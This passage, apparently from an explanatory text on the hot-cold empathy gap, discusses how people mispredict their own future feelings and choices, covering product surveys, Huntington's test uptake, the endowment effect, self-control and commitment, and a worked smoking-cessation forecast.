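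The rule can be written with two fractions. Let q be the share of a discomfort that calm people foresee, here 0.5, and k the share of the pain of paying that they feel in a survey, here 0.8. If R is the real value of relief from the discomfort, people say they would pay

qR ÷ k

for product A. This is too low whenever q is smaller than k, too high whenever q is larger, and correct by accident when the two are equal. If G is the benefit of product B and C the real cost of its unpleasantness, people say they would pay

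(G − qC) ÷ k

although B is really worth G − C. As long as B is worth buying at all, this answer is too high, because underestimating the discomfort and underestimating the pain of paying both push it up. For A, the two errors work against each other, as they did when people bid to avoid unpleasant food in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*.

In the snack experiments, people foresaw roughly two-thirds of the effect of hunger. With q at a similar level, 0.7, people would say they would pay $35 for A, which is only $5 too low, but $40 for B, which is twice its real value. So a modest empathy gap is more likely to make a firm overrate an unpleasant product than miss a good remedy. If people overstated prices by a factor of three, the average List and Gallet found, they would say $60 for A even with q at 0.5, which is too high instead of too low.

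The rule also assumes that people buy in the state in which they use the product, but many don't. Someone may buy the back-pain device on a comfortable afternoon, pay about what a calm person would, and discover its full value only that night. A survey of calm people might then predict first sales quite well but underestimate repeat sales and recommendations. For product B, the first buyers would pay too much and then return it or leave it in a drawer. A firm that looked only at the first month's sales might conclude that its survey had been accurate.

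People overestimate some unpleasant states. Healthy people expected life on dialysis to be worse than patients said it was, so they might overvalue a device that made it easier. People are more likely to underestimate short, strong feelings that change what they want at the time than lasting conditions that they get used to. Kang and Camerer suggest that their result may be relevant to insurance, alarm systems and dentist visits, which people also pay for to avoid something bad, but they caution that nobody has tested whether it extends to less bodily cases, such as buying an extended warranty.

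### The test for Huntington's disease

The predictive test for Huntington's disease is a rare case in which researchers asked people about a product before it existed and could later see how many used it. Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age, and no treatment prevents it. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. Scientists found the gene's approximate location in 1983, clinics began offering a predictive test a few years later, and a direct test for the gene followed in 1993.

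In most surveys before the test was available, well over half of people at risk said they would take it. Once clinics offered it, far fewer took it. In Britain and Canada, fewer than one in five people at risk had done so by around 2000.

The test resembles product B. Knowing the result helps people plan their career, savings and family, but getting it is frightening. People may think mostly about planning while the test is only a prospect, then mostly about the possibility of bad news once the appointment is a few days away. An empathy gap would then produce this drop, as it did when students agreed to tell a funny story and backed out when the time came.

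Part of the drop could be due to who answered the surveys. People who take part in research on the disease may be keener to know their result than those who avoid the subject, whereas the later figures cover everyone at risk. But this probably can't explain the whole drop. Suppose two-thirds of respondents said they would take the test, and respondents were twice as likely as others at risk to take it. If one in five people at risk took it overall, at most about 40% of respondents would have, well short of two-thirds.

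People also have good reasons to decline the test that are unrelated to mispredicting fear. The result can't help them prevent the disease, may affect their insurance, and may reveal something about a parent or an identical twin who doesn't want to know. The early version of the test also required blood samples from relatives and could not give a fully certain answer. Some people who said they would take the test may still have intended to do so later, for instance when deciding whether to have children.

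But a reason can explain the drop only if it mattered more at the clinic than in the survey. People at risk already knew there was no treatment when they said they would take the test. The lack of treatment can explain why someone would never want the result, but it does not easily explain why people changed their minds, unless they had expected a treatment to arrive with the test. Problems with insurance and relatives are better candidates, because a person might overlook them until a counsellor brings them up. Fear is also a good candidate, because it tends to grow as the result gets closer.

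The uptake figures don't show whether people stayed away out of fear or because of these practical problems. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people from the first question to the clinic, ask at each stage how frightened they were and what they expected to do, and record when they dropped out. If people withdrew mainly in the last days before getting a result, after they had heard about the practical drawbacks, fear would be the more likely cause. It would be even harder to judge whether they were wrong to withdraw. A frightened person may overestimate how long bad news would make them miserable, in which case their earlier, calmer answer was the better guide.

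The case is a warning to forecasters, even without an agreed cause. The people surveyed knew the disease from their own families and had thought about it for years, so they were far better informed than most people who answer questions about a new product. Even so, a forecast based on their answers would have been several times the actual demand.

### What ownership changes

People also mispredict how they will feel about a product once they own it. Owners typically demand more money to give up an object than buyers would pay for it. Economists call this the endowment effect. One explanation is that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases, which would make parting with a possession a hot state.

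Loewenstein and Adler (1995) found in a coffee-mug experiment at two universities that people who didn't yet own a mug underestimated how much they would ask to sell it once they owned it. Van Boven and colleagues later tested whether the size of this error depends on the object. They randomly assigned 76 students to be owners or potential buyers of a chocolate bar or a highlighter pen. Each student gave a price and predicted the price they would give in the other role.

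| | Chocolate bar | Highlighter |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' highest price | $1.06 | $0.97 |
| Buyers' prediction of their own selling price as owners | $1.13 | $1.14 |
| Owners' lowest selling price | $2.52 | $1.66 |
| Owners' prediction of their own price as buyers | $1.70 | $1.21 |

Buyers expected owning the chocolate bar to add 7 cents to its value, but owners valued it $1.46 more than buyers did. For the highlighter, buyers expected a difference of 17 cents, and the actual difference was 69 cents. The larger underestimate for the chocolate fits the idea that the error grows as the feeling gets stronger.

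Owners made a smaller error in the other direction. They thought they would pay $1.70 for the chocolate if they didn't own it, 64 cents more than buyers offered. In the projection-bias model, α is about 0.95 for the chocolate buyers and 0.44 for the owners. The model assumes that the error is equally strong in both directions, an assumption that seems to fit hunger better than ownership. One reason may be that every owner had recently been without the chocolate bar, while the buyers had never had it.

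These estimates are rough because each group had only about 19 students. Some owners may also have asked for a high price out of habit, as sellers do when they expect to bargain. And people sometimes predict the effect of ownership better than this. In earlier mug experiments by Van Boven and colleagues, buyers were willing to pay $1.69 on average but guessed that owners would ask for $4.18. Owners asked for $5.78, so the buyers had predicted more than half of the difference, though they were predicting other people's prices rather than their own.

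Ownership and discomfort affect a sales forecast at different points. Someone deciding whether to buy the chocolate doesn't yet feel attached to it, so a survey that leaves out attachment may still predict the first sale. But it will tend to underestimate how many customers keep a product, refuse to sell it second-hand or renew a subscription. For product B, attachment may hide part of the mistake, because some disappointed buyers will keep what they wouldn't buy again.

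### What survey remedies correct

Researchers have several ways to make survey answers more realistic. The simplest is what economists call a cheap-talk script. Before asking for a price, the interviewer explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks respondents to answer as if they had to pay now. Another is to follow each yes with a question about how certain the person is. If 400 people say they would buy a product but only 200 are very sure, the researcher counts 200 buyers.

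In the 462 comparisons mentioned above, both remedies significantly reduced hypothetical bias, and remedies in general worked better for private goods than for public ones. Researchers don't fully agree about how far to trust the remedies. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) is another large meta-analysis, and Quality Assurance Magazine's account of it, *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, notes that some earlier studies cast doubt on such techniques. Penn called for more tests of new methods and of combinations of methods. Hu would like to build an app that estimates the likely bias from a study's features, so that researchers can adjust their results.

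Changing the form of the question may also help. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, recommend asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then converting stated intentions into estimates of true ones. Someone who sees a 30% chance of buying has to answer no to a yes-or-no question, although 100 such people might buy 30 units.

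These remedies all address people's tendency to say yes too readily or to treat imaginary money as free, but they don't help a calm person feel discomfort. In the two-product example, even a perfect reminder would remove only the money error, leaving B overrated and A more underrated than before. A certainty question could lower the forecast for A even further, because it excludes people who doubt that they would need the relief.

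The most direct way to prevent careless answers is to make choices binding, and firms can sometimes do this before a product is on sale. Kang and Camerer describe a method in which people make many hypothetical choices, knowing that the researchers will use them to infer one further choice and actually carry it out. A firm that has built only one version of its product could therefore ask about many versions and sell people the one that exists. But a binding order placed while calm still reflects what the buyer wants while calm, and the buyer may later wish to back out, as the students with the funny stories did.

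Trial use can supply the missing feeling. After a week of sleeping in the harness, people know what wearing it is like and, if it helped, what it is like for their back pain to ease at night. When the firm asks them also matters, since people who had put a hand in ice water while distracted agreed to more of it a week later than people asked at once. A trial also turns people into something like owners, so the amount they would want for giving the device back will include an attachment that shoppers don't have. Asking what they would pay for another one comes closer to a new customer's decision.

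A firm without a prototype can simulate one. Harz, Hohenberg and Homburg (2022), in *Virtual Reality in New Product Development*, worked with companies about to launch two new durable products. The researchers had 631 potential buyers explore the products in a virtual shop, where software recorded what they looked at and bought. They combined these records with expected advertising, word of mouth and market size to forecast sales, then compared the forecasts with a year of real sales.

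The full-year forecast was off by 1.9% for the first product and 20% for the second, but the second error disappeared when the researchers replaced planned advertising spending with actual spending. Monthly forecasts were less accurate, with average errors of 19% for the first product and 44% for the second. The same adjustment reduced the second product's monthly error to 27%. Harz and colleagues report that their approach improved monthly accuracy by more than 30% over the best existing method they tried.

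These results show that people's choices about an unlaunched product can be very informative. In a separate laboratory experiment with 210 people, those who used virtual reality were more consistent in what they looked at, preferred and bought than those who saw real products on a shelf. Harz and colleagues attribute this to a more vivid simulation and a stronger sense of being there.

But two products are a small sample, and both belonged to categories with monthly sales figures that the researchers could obtain. They needed those figures to estimate how many people would be shopping. For a product that creates its own category, as GO's computer largely did, there would be no equivalent figures. A virtual shop also reproduces only the experience of buying, and people sometimes mispredict a different experience, such as sleeping in a harness, which they can't learn about by examining the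 harness on a screen.

The best time to ask therefore depends on what the firm wants to forecast. To estimate first sales of a product that people buy when they are comfortable, it should question comfortable people and correct for the usual overstatement. To predict whether buyers will keep using the product, it should ask people who have used it where and when they will feel its effects. It shouldn't rely only on answers given at the worst moment, because a person with severe back pain at three in the morning may promise to pay more than they will spend once the pain eases.

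## Tests of ways to predict oneself better

Someone who knows about the empathy gap could try to correct for it by multiplying the change they expect. Full students in the snack experiment foresaw about 43 of the 62 cents that hunger added to a snack's value, so a full person could multiply by about 1.45. But this works only if they know how large their error is and the error is moderate. The chocolate buyers foresaw 7 cents of a $1.46 difference, so they would have to multiply by about 21, and a guess that was off by 5 cents would change the answer by about a dollar. Most remedies therefore try to improve the forecast or to make less depend on it.

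### Imagining the state

Nordgren tested whether people can correct their judgment when told to. The experiment had 148 Amsterdam students, some of whom first did a tiring memory task. All then read about a student who had studied less than planned and blamed fatigue, and rated from 1 to 7 how much fatigue had mattered. Nordgren told some rested students to answer as if they were tired, and some tired students not to let their tiredness affect their answers. The instructions made no detectable difference. Tired students who received them still gave an average rating of 5.1, and rested students 4.1.

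This is a weak test of imagination, since students may have followed the instruction without picturing anything. They were also explaining someone else's lapse rather than predicting their own behaviour. Steinmetz, Tausen and Risen (2018), in *Mental Simulation of Visceral States Affects Preferences and Behavior*, had people imagine a state more thoroughly. According to The Psychologist, 300 people in one of their studies spent 60 seconds imagining in detail that they were very hot, cold, hungry or full, then wrote about how they would feel and act. Those who imagined being hungry were more likely to prefer a date at a restaurant to one at the cinema. Imagining a state also changed which foods people chose.

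Imagination can change people's answers without making them more accurate. Suppose a full person's bid for a snack they will eat when hungry is 19 cents too low. Imagining hunger would improve the bid if it added 10 cents, but adding 50 cents would make the bid 31 cents too high, a larger error than before. To tell whether imagining hunger helps, researchers would have to bring people back hungry and see what they want then.

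Imagining food can also make people hungry. In *Pleasure or Health?*, average hunger ratings rose from 4.5 to 5.2 after people imagined eating a tempting food. A dieter who imagines a craving may therefore bring on some of it. That might improve the forecast, but it is a poor idea when tempting food is within reach. Full people also imagine flavours less vividly than hungry people do, so the method is weakest when people are full, which is when they most need it. According to Science 2.0, earlier attempts to help people imagine future events more accurately had generally failed.

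### Learning from experience

Loewenstein doubts that experience makes people much better at predicting themselves. He told Social Science Space that however often people's feelings change, "it just seems we don't learn about this." The 1984 study of women in labour offers some support. Nordgren reports that women in the study who had given birth before misjudged their tolerance for pain as often as first-time mothers did.

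One of Nordgren's experiments suggests why people might not learn from their lapses. Forty students took a memory test with one arm in ice water. They remembered 5.5 digits on average, compared with 6.4 for students with an arm in room-temperature water. About ten minutes later, the experimenters told them they had done badly and asked why. Students who had put their arm back in the ice water rated its influence at 5.4 out of 7, while those no longer in pain rated it at 4.4 and blamed their own character more. Nobody knows the correct rating, and students with an arm in ice water could hardly overlook the cold. But if people blame a lapse on weak willpower once the feeling has gone, they may conclude that they only need to try harder next time.

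People learn something when feedback is quick and clear. Van Boven and colleagues gave some participants $10 to buy a mug on someone else's behalf. These agents made one offer, and if it met the owner's secret minimum price, they kept the change. They offered $6.19 on average, although an offer of $8 would have earned them the most. Other agents raised their offers over four rounds. When the experimenters then switched to a different object of similar value, these agents' first offers were again far too low. They had learned what owners wanted for one object, but not that owning something makes people value it more.

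Giving agents a mug of their own worked better. They predicted they would want $5.91 to sell it, while agents without a mug predicted $5.06. The agents with mugs also made higher offers and larger profits. They had the feeling of owning a mug at the time, so the result doesn't show that they would have remembered that feeling a week later.

*Too much experience* (2014) concludes that some experience often helps people judge others' feelings, but that too much can impair their judgment. In one experiment, Troy Campbell and his co-authors had people copy out a joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less funny and, as Duke Today (2014) reports, thought that others would too. The team found similar errors about shocking pictures, motorcycle stunts and the noise of vacuum cleaners. The experiments were about predicting other people, but the same error could affect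 predictions about oneself. Someone who swam in cold water every day last summer may sign up for a January swim remembering how easy it had become and forgetting how much the first few swims hurt.

A brief trial can mislead in the opposite way. Van Boven and colleagues point out that wearing a blindfold shows people what becoming blind is like, but not what living with blindness is like after years of adapting. A trial is most useful when it covers the period that matters for the decision, which for a single painful examination is the first few minutes. The first day of a year-long treatment could be a poor guide to the rest of it.

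### Other people's reports and one's own record

Instead of imagining an experience, people can ask someone who has already had it. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with five-minute speed dates. Before meeting a man, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date. According to Time, she saw either his photograph and a short profile or another woman's 1-to-100 rating of a date with him. Predictions based only on the other woman's rating were more accurate. A second experiment, in which 88 students received an evaluation from a peer, had the same result.

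According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), asking someone else makes people 30 to 60 percent more likely to predict their experience accurately. The speed-date experiment was small, though, with 25 women according to the paper's abstract and 33 according to Time. Participants expected the profile or other information about the event to help more than someone else's reaction, so people may not ask someone else even when they can.

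It is less clear how well asking someone who has had the experience works for the empathy gap. Gilbert and colleagues asked people to predict their enjoyment, not what they would choose while in pain or craving a drug. Someone who has recovered from a painful treatment may also have forgotten how it affected them, as people left out of the ball-tossing game forgot how bad they had felt. Someone who has got used to an experience may underestimate how hard it is at first. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Shocking Will Others Find Lady Gaga?*, Campbell advises reminding a local that you aren't used to heat before asking whether the desert is too hot for a hike, and expecting them to underestimate the heat even then.

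For these reasons, it is probably better to ask people what they did than how they remember feeling. "Did you ask for the sedative?" has a more reliable answer than "How bad was it?" Records covering many people are better still, because one person may be unusual. Nordgren describes a study by Lynch and Bonnie in which only 15% of teenagers who smoked occasionally expected to be smoking five years later, but 43% were. Among those who smoked a pack a day, 30% expected to be smoking and over 70% were. If these teenagers had known how many older students like them were still smoking, they could have made much better forecasts without having to imagine addiction.

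A person's own past behaviour has the advantage of coming from someone with the same body and habits. For participants in the Berkeley gym experiment, past attendance would have predicted future attendance far better than their own forecasts did. But people have to count what they did and be wary of their explanations for it. A student who has missed four deadlines may blame laziness each time and feel sure that this term will be different, but the missed deadlines are better evidence than that feeling.

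Past behaviour is less useful when the situation is new or has changed. Someone who has never had surgery has no past choices about it to consult, so what other patients did is a better guide. When a situation has changed, it helps to ask whether the change removes what stopped the person before. Someone who used to skip the gym because it was an hour away may go more often once one opens next door.

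### Confidence in one's self-control

People who underestimate a craving may also see no need to avoid it. *The Restraint Bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) is named for people's tendency to overestimate how well they can control their impulses. It reports four studies that tested the consequences of this tendency.

In the first study, 72 students did either a short memory task or a long, tiring one. The tired students thought they had less control over mental fatigue. They planned to leave 53% of their studying to the last week of the next semester, compared with 59% for the others, but this difference alone doesn't show which group planned better.

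The second study also recorded what people did. The researchers offered snacks to people going into or coming out of a cafeteria. Anyone who brought their snack back uneaten a week later would get €4 and keep the snack. Hungry people tended to pick their second or third favourite, while people who had just eaten picked their first or second. All 79 people in the analysis said they intended to return the snack, but only 39 did. Of those who had been hungry when choosing, 60% returned it, compared with 39% of those who had been full, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People chose when to have lunch, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some people may also have forgotten to come back.

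In the third study, the researchers changed people's confidence directly by giving 53 student smokers a bogus test and telling them, at random, that they had high or low self-control. The smokers then had to watch the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking, for a prize that grew with the temptation they accepted. As National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb* explains, they could leave the cigarette in another room, put it on the desk, hold it or keep it unlit in their mouth. Those told they had high self-control typically held it, while the others typically left it on the desk. Live Science's *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests* reports that about 33% of the first group smoked, compared with just over 11% of the second. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly nine people smoked in the first and three in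 the second, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But because the researchers assigned the test results at random, this is the best evidence that confidence itself can lead people to choose more temptation than they can resist.

The last study followed 55 people who had not smoked for at least three weeks. The more confident they were, the less they tried to avoid temptations such as the company of other smokers, and the more likely they were to have relapsed four months later. Weaker cravings would not explain this result, because they should have made the confident people less likely to relapse. But the confident people may have been less committed to quitting, since they were also more likely to think they could have an occasional cigarette.

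These results support avoiding temptation instead of planning to resist it, but they don't show how to make people less confident for long. Jarrett (2009), in *Step away from the cookie jar!*, quotes the researchers as calling this an urgent task for future research. Nordgren also warns that people who think they have no self-control may not try to change.

### When to decide

Students in the snack experiment bid consistently when their hunger did not change, so the simplest way for people to avoid the error is to decide in the state they will be in when they experience the result. They can plan tomorrow's dinner at dinnertime, or decide after a day's work whether to take an evening class. When they can't reproduce the state, a related feeling may help, as the frightening film helped students deciding whether to perform.

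This advice works less well for goals that people pursue against their cravings. Nordgren found that smokers who were craving a cigarette felt less able to quit and planned to do less toward quitting. Hungry dieters planned to lose less weight than dieters who had just eaten. Craving may have made their forecasts more realistic, but it is a bad state in which to decide whether quitting is worthwhile, because most of the benefits come after the craving has passed. A smoker can predict how hard quitting will be during a craving and decide whether to quit when calmer.

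A cooling-off period helps with the opposite problem, when people decide in a hot state but live with the result in a cold one. It has to last long enough for the feeling to pass. An hour may be enough for hunger, but someone who buys a coat during a cold spell may need weeks. A wait before delivery should work better than a right to return the goods, because owners become attached to what they have and returning it takes effort. But a cooling-off period can also lead people to reverse a good decision. A person with toothache may book a dentist and cancel when the pain fades, although the tooth still needs treatment.

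When people wait and then reconsider a choice, they can become more emotional and take more risk. In *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking*, Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018) had 137 people choose between pairs of lotteries four weeks before the draw, then let them choose again on the day. By then, people had more negative feelings but chose the riskier lottery slightly more often, in 11.2 of every 20 pairs instead of 10.2. The researchers had expected them to become more cautious. A control experiment with 85 people suggested that seeing the same lotteries twice did not cause the increase. The increase came mainly from men, which the researchers had not predicted. The study did not test cooling-off laws, since people first chose when the draw was far away and became more emotional as it approached.

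### When to bind oneself

People can also set a penalty for changing their minds, or make it impossible to do so. As the earlier examples showed, this can help someone with present bias, who would back out only because the downside is immediate, but it can stop someone with projection bias from correcting a mistake.

People may find it hard to tell which bias they have. One clue is whether they still want to be bound during the hot state or just after it. A smoker who wakes up craving a cigarette and still wants someone to hide the packet is probably not making a cold-state error. Someone who wants to be bound only when calm has more reason to be careful, especially if keeping the commitment would mean enduring severe pain. They could choose a penalty small enough that they can still back out if the experience is much worse than they expected.

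The people who most need a commitment may be the least likely to make one. In another of Nordgren's experiments, 54 men thought they were signing up for a fertility study that paid €500 for three weeks of sexual abstinence. Each had to choose a penalty of up to €30 to pay if he failed. Men who had just watched an erotic film chose €7.63 on average, and men who had watched a fashion show chose €5.37. The fertility study did not exist, so the experiment could not test whether the larger penalties would have helped.

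*Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* reports that smokers were worse than non-smokers at anticipating changes in their own preferences and acting on them. This seems to be partly because they said they valued larger, later rewards more than their choices implied. People who overrate their patience have little reason to restrict their future choices.

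### A worked forecast: giving up smoking

Suppose a smoker has just finished a cigarette, plans to quit tomorrow without help, and is 70% sure they will never smoke again. Quitting is like an unpleasant treatment because the discomfort comes first and most of the benefit comes later. The numbers below are invented, except for the relapse rate.

The smoker should start with how often other people succeed in quitting. *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse* reports that 95% of unassisted attempts to quit eventually end in relapse, so the starting forecast should be a 5% chance of success rather than 70%.

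Being more determined than most may raise the smoker's chance of quitting only slightly. About 50 in 1,000 attempts succeed. Suppose that 90% of the people who succeed felt this determined beforehand, and so did 60% of those who fail. That makes 45 successes and 570 failures among the determined, so their chance of success is 45 in 615, or about 7%, up from 5% overall. The increase is small because so many people who relapse also felt determined. The results on restraint bias suggest that confidence in one's self-control might even lower the chance.

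Next, the smoker should look at their own record. If two earlier attempts both ended at parties within a fortnight, that shows where the next attempt is likely to fail, though it is no reason to raise the forecast. They should also repeat the forecast before the first cigarette of the morning, when they can feel the craving, and use that answer to decide how many precautions to take. They might throw out their cigarettes, skip parties for the first month and ask friends not to smoke near them. They could also get treatment, although relapse rates remain high even with effective treatment. Suppose all this doubles the chance of success to 14%.

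Finally, the smoker considers giving a friend €100 to keep if the smoker relapses. Suppose quitting is worth €5,000 to the smoker and the deposit would raise their chance of quitting from 14% to 17%. The extra three percentage points are worth €150, and an 83% chance of losing €100 is an expected loss of €83, so the deposit is worthwhile. If it raised the chance by only one point, it would bring €50 and cost €85, so the smoker would do better without it. At the original forecast of 70%, the smoker would have thought the deposit cheap but hardly necessary.

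A patient starting a drug that causes nausea could forecast in the same way whether they will finish the course, using the share of earlier patients who did. A deposit would be riskier for them, because if the side effects turned out to outweigh the benefit, the penalty would push them to continue a treatment they should stop. They could instead agree to speak to their doctor before stopping, which would protect them from quitting over one bad evening but still let them stop if their forecast was wrong.
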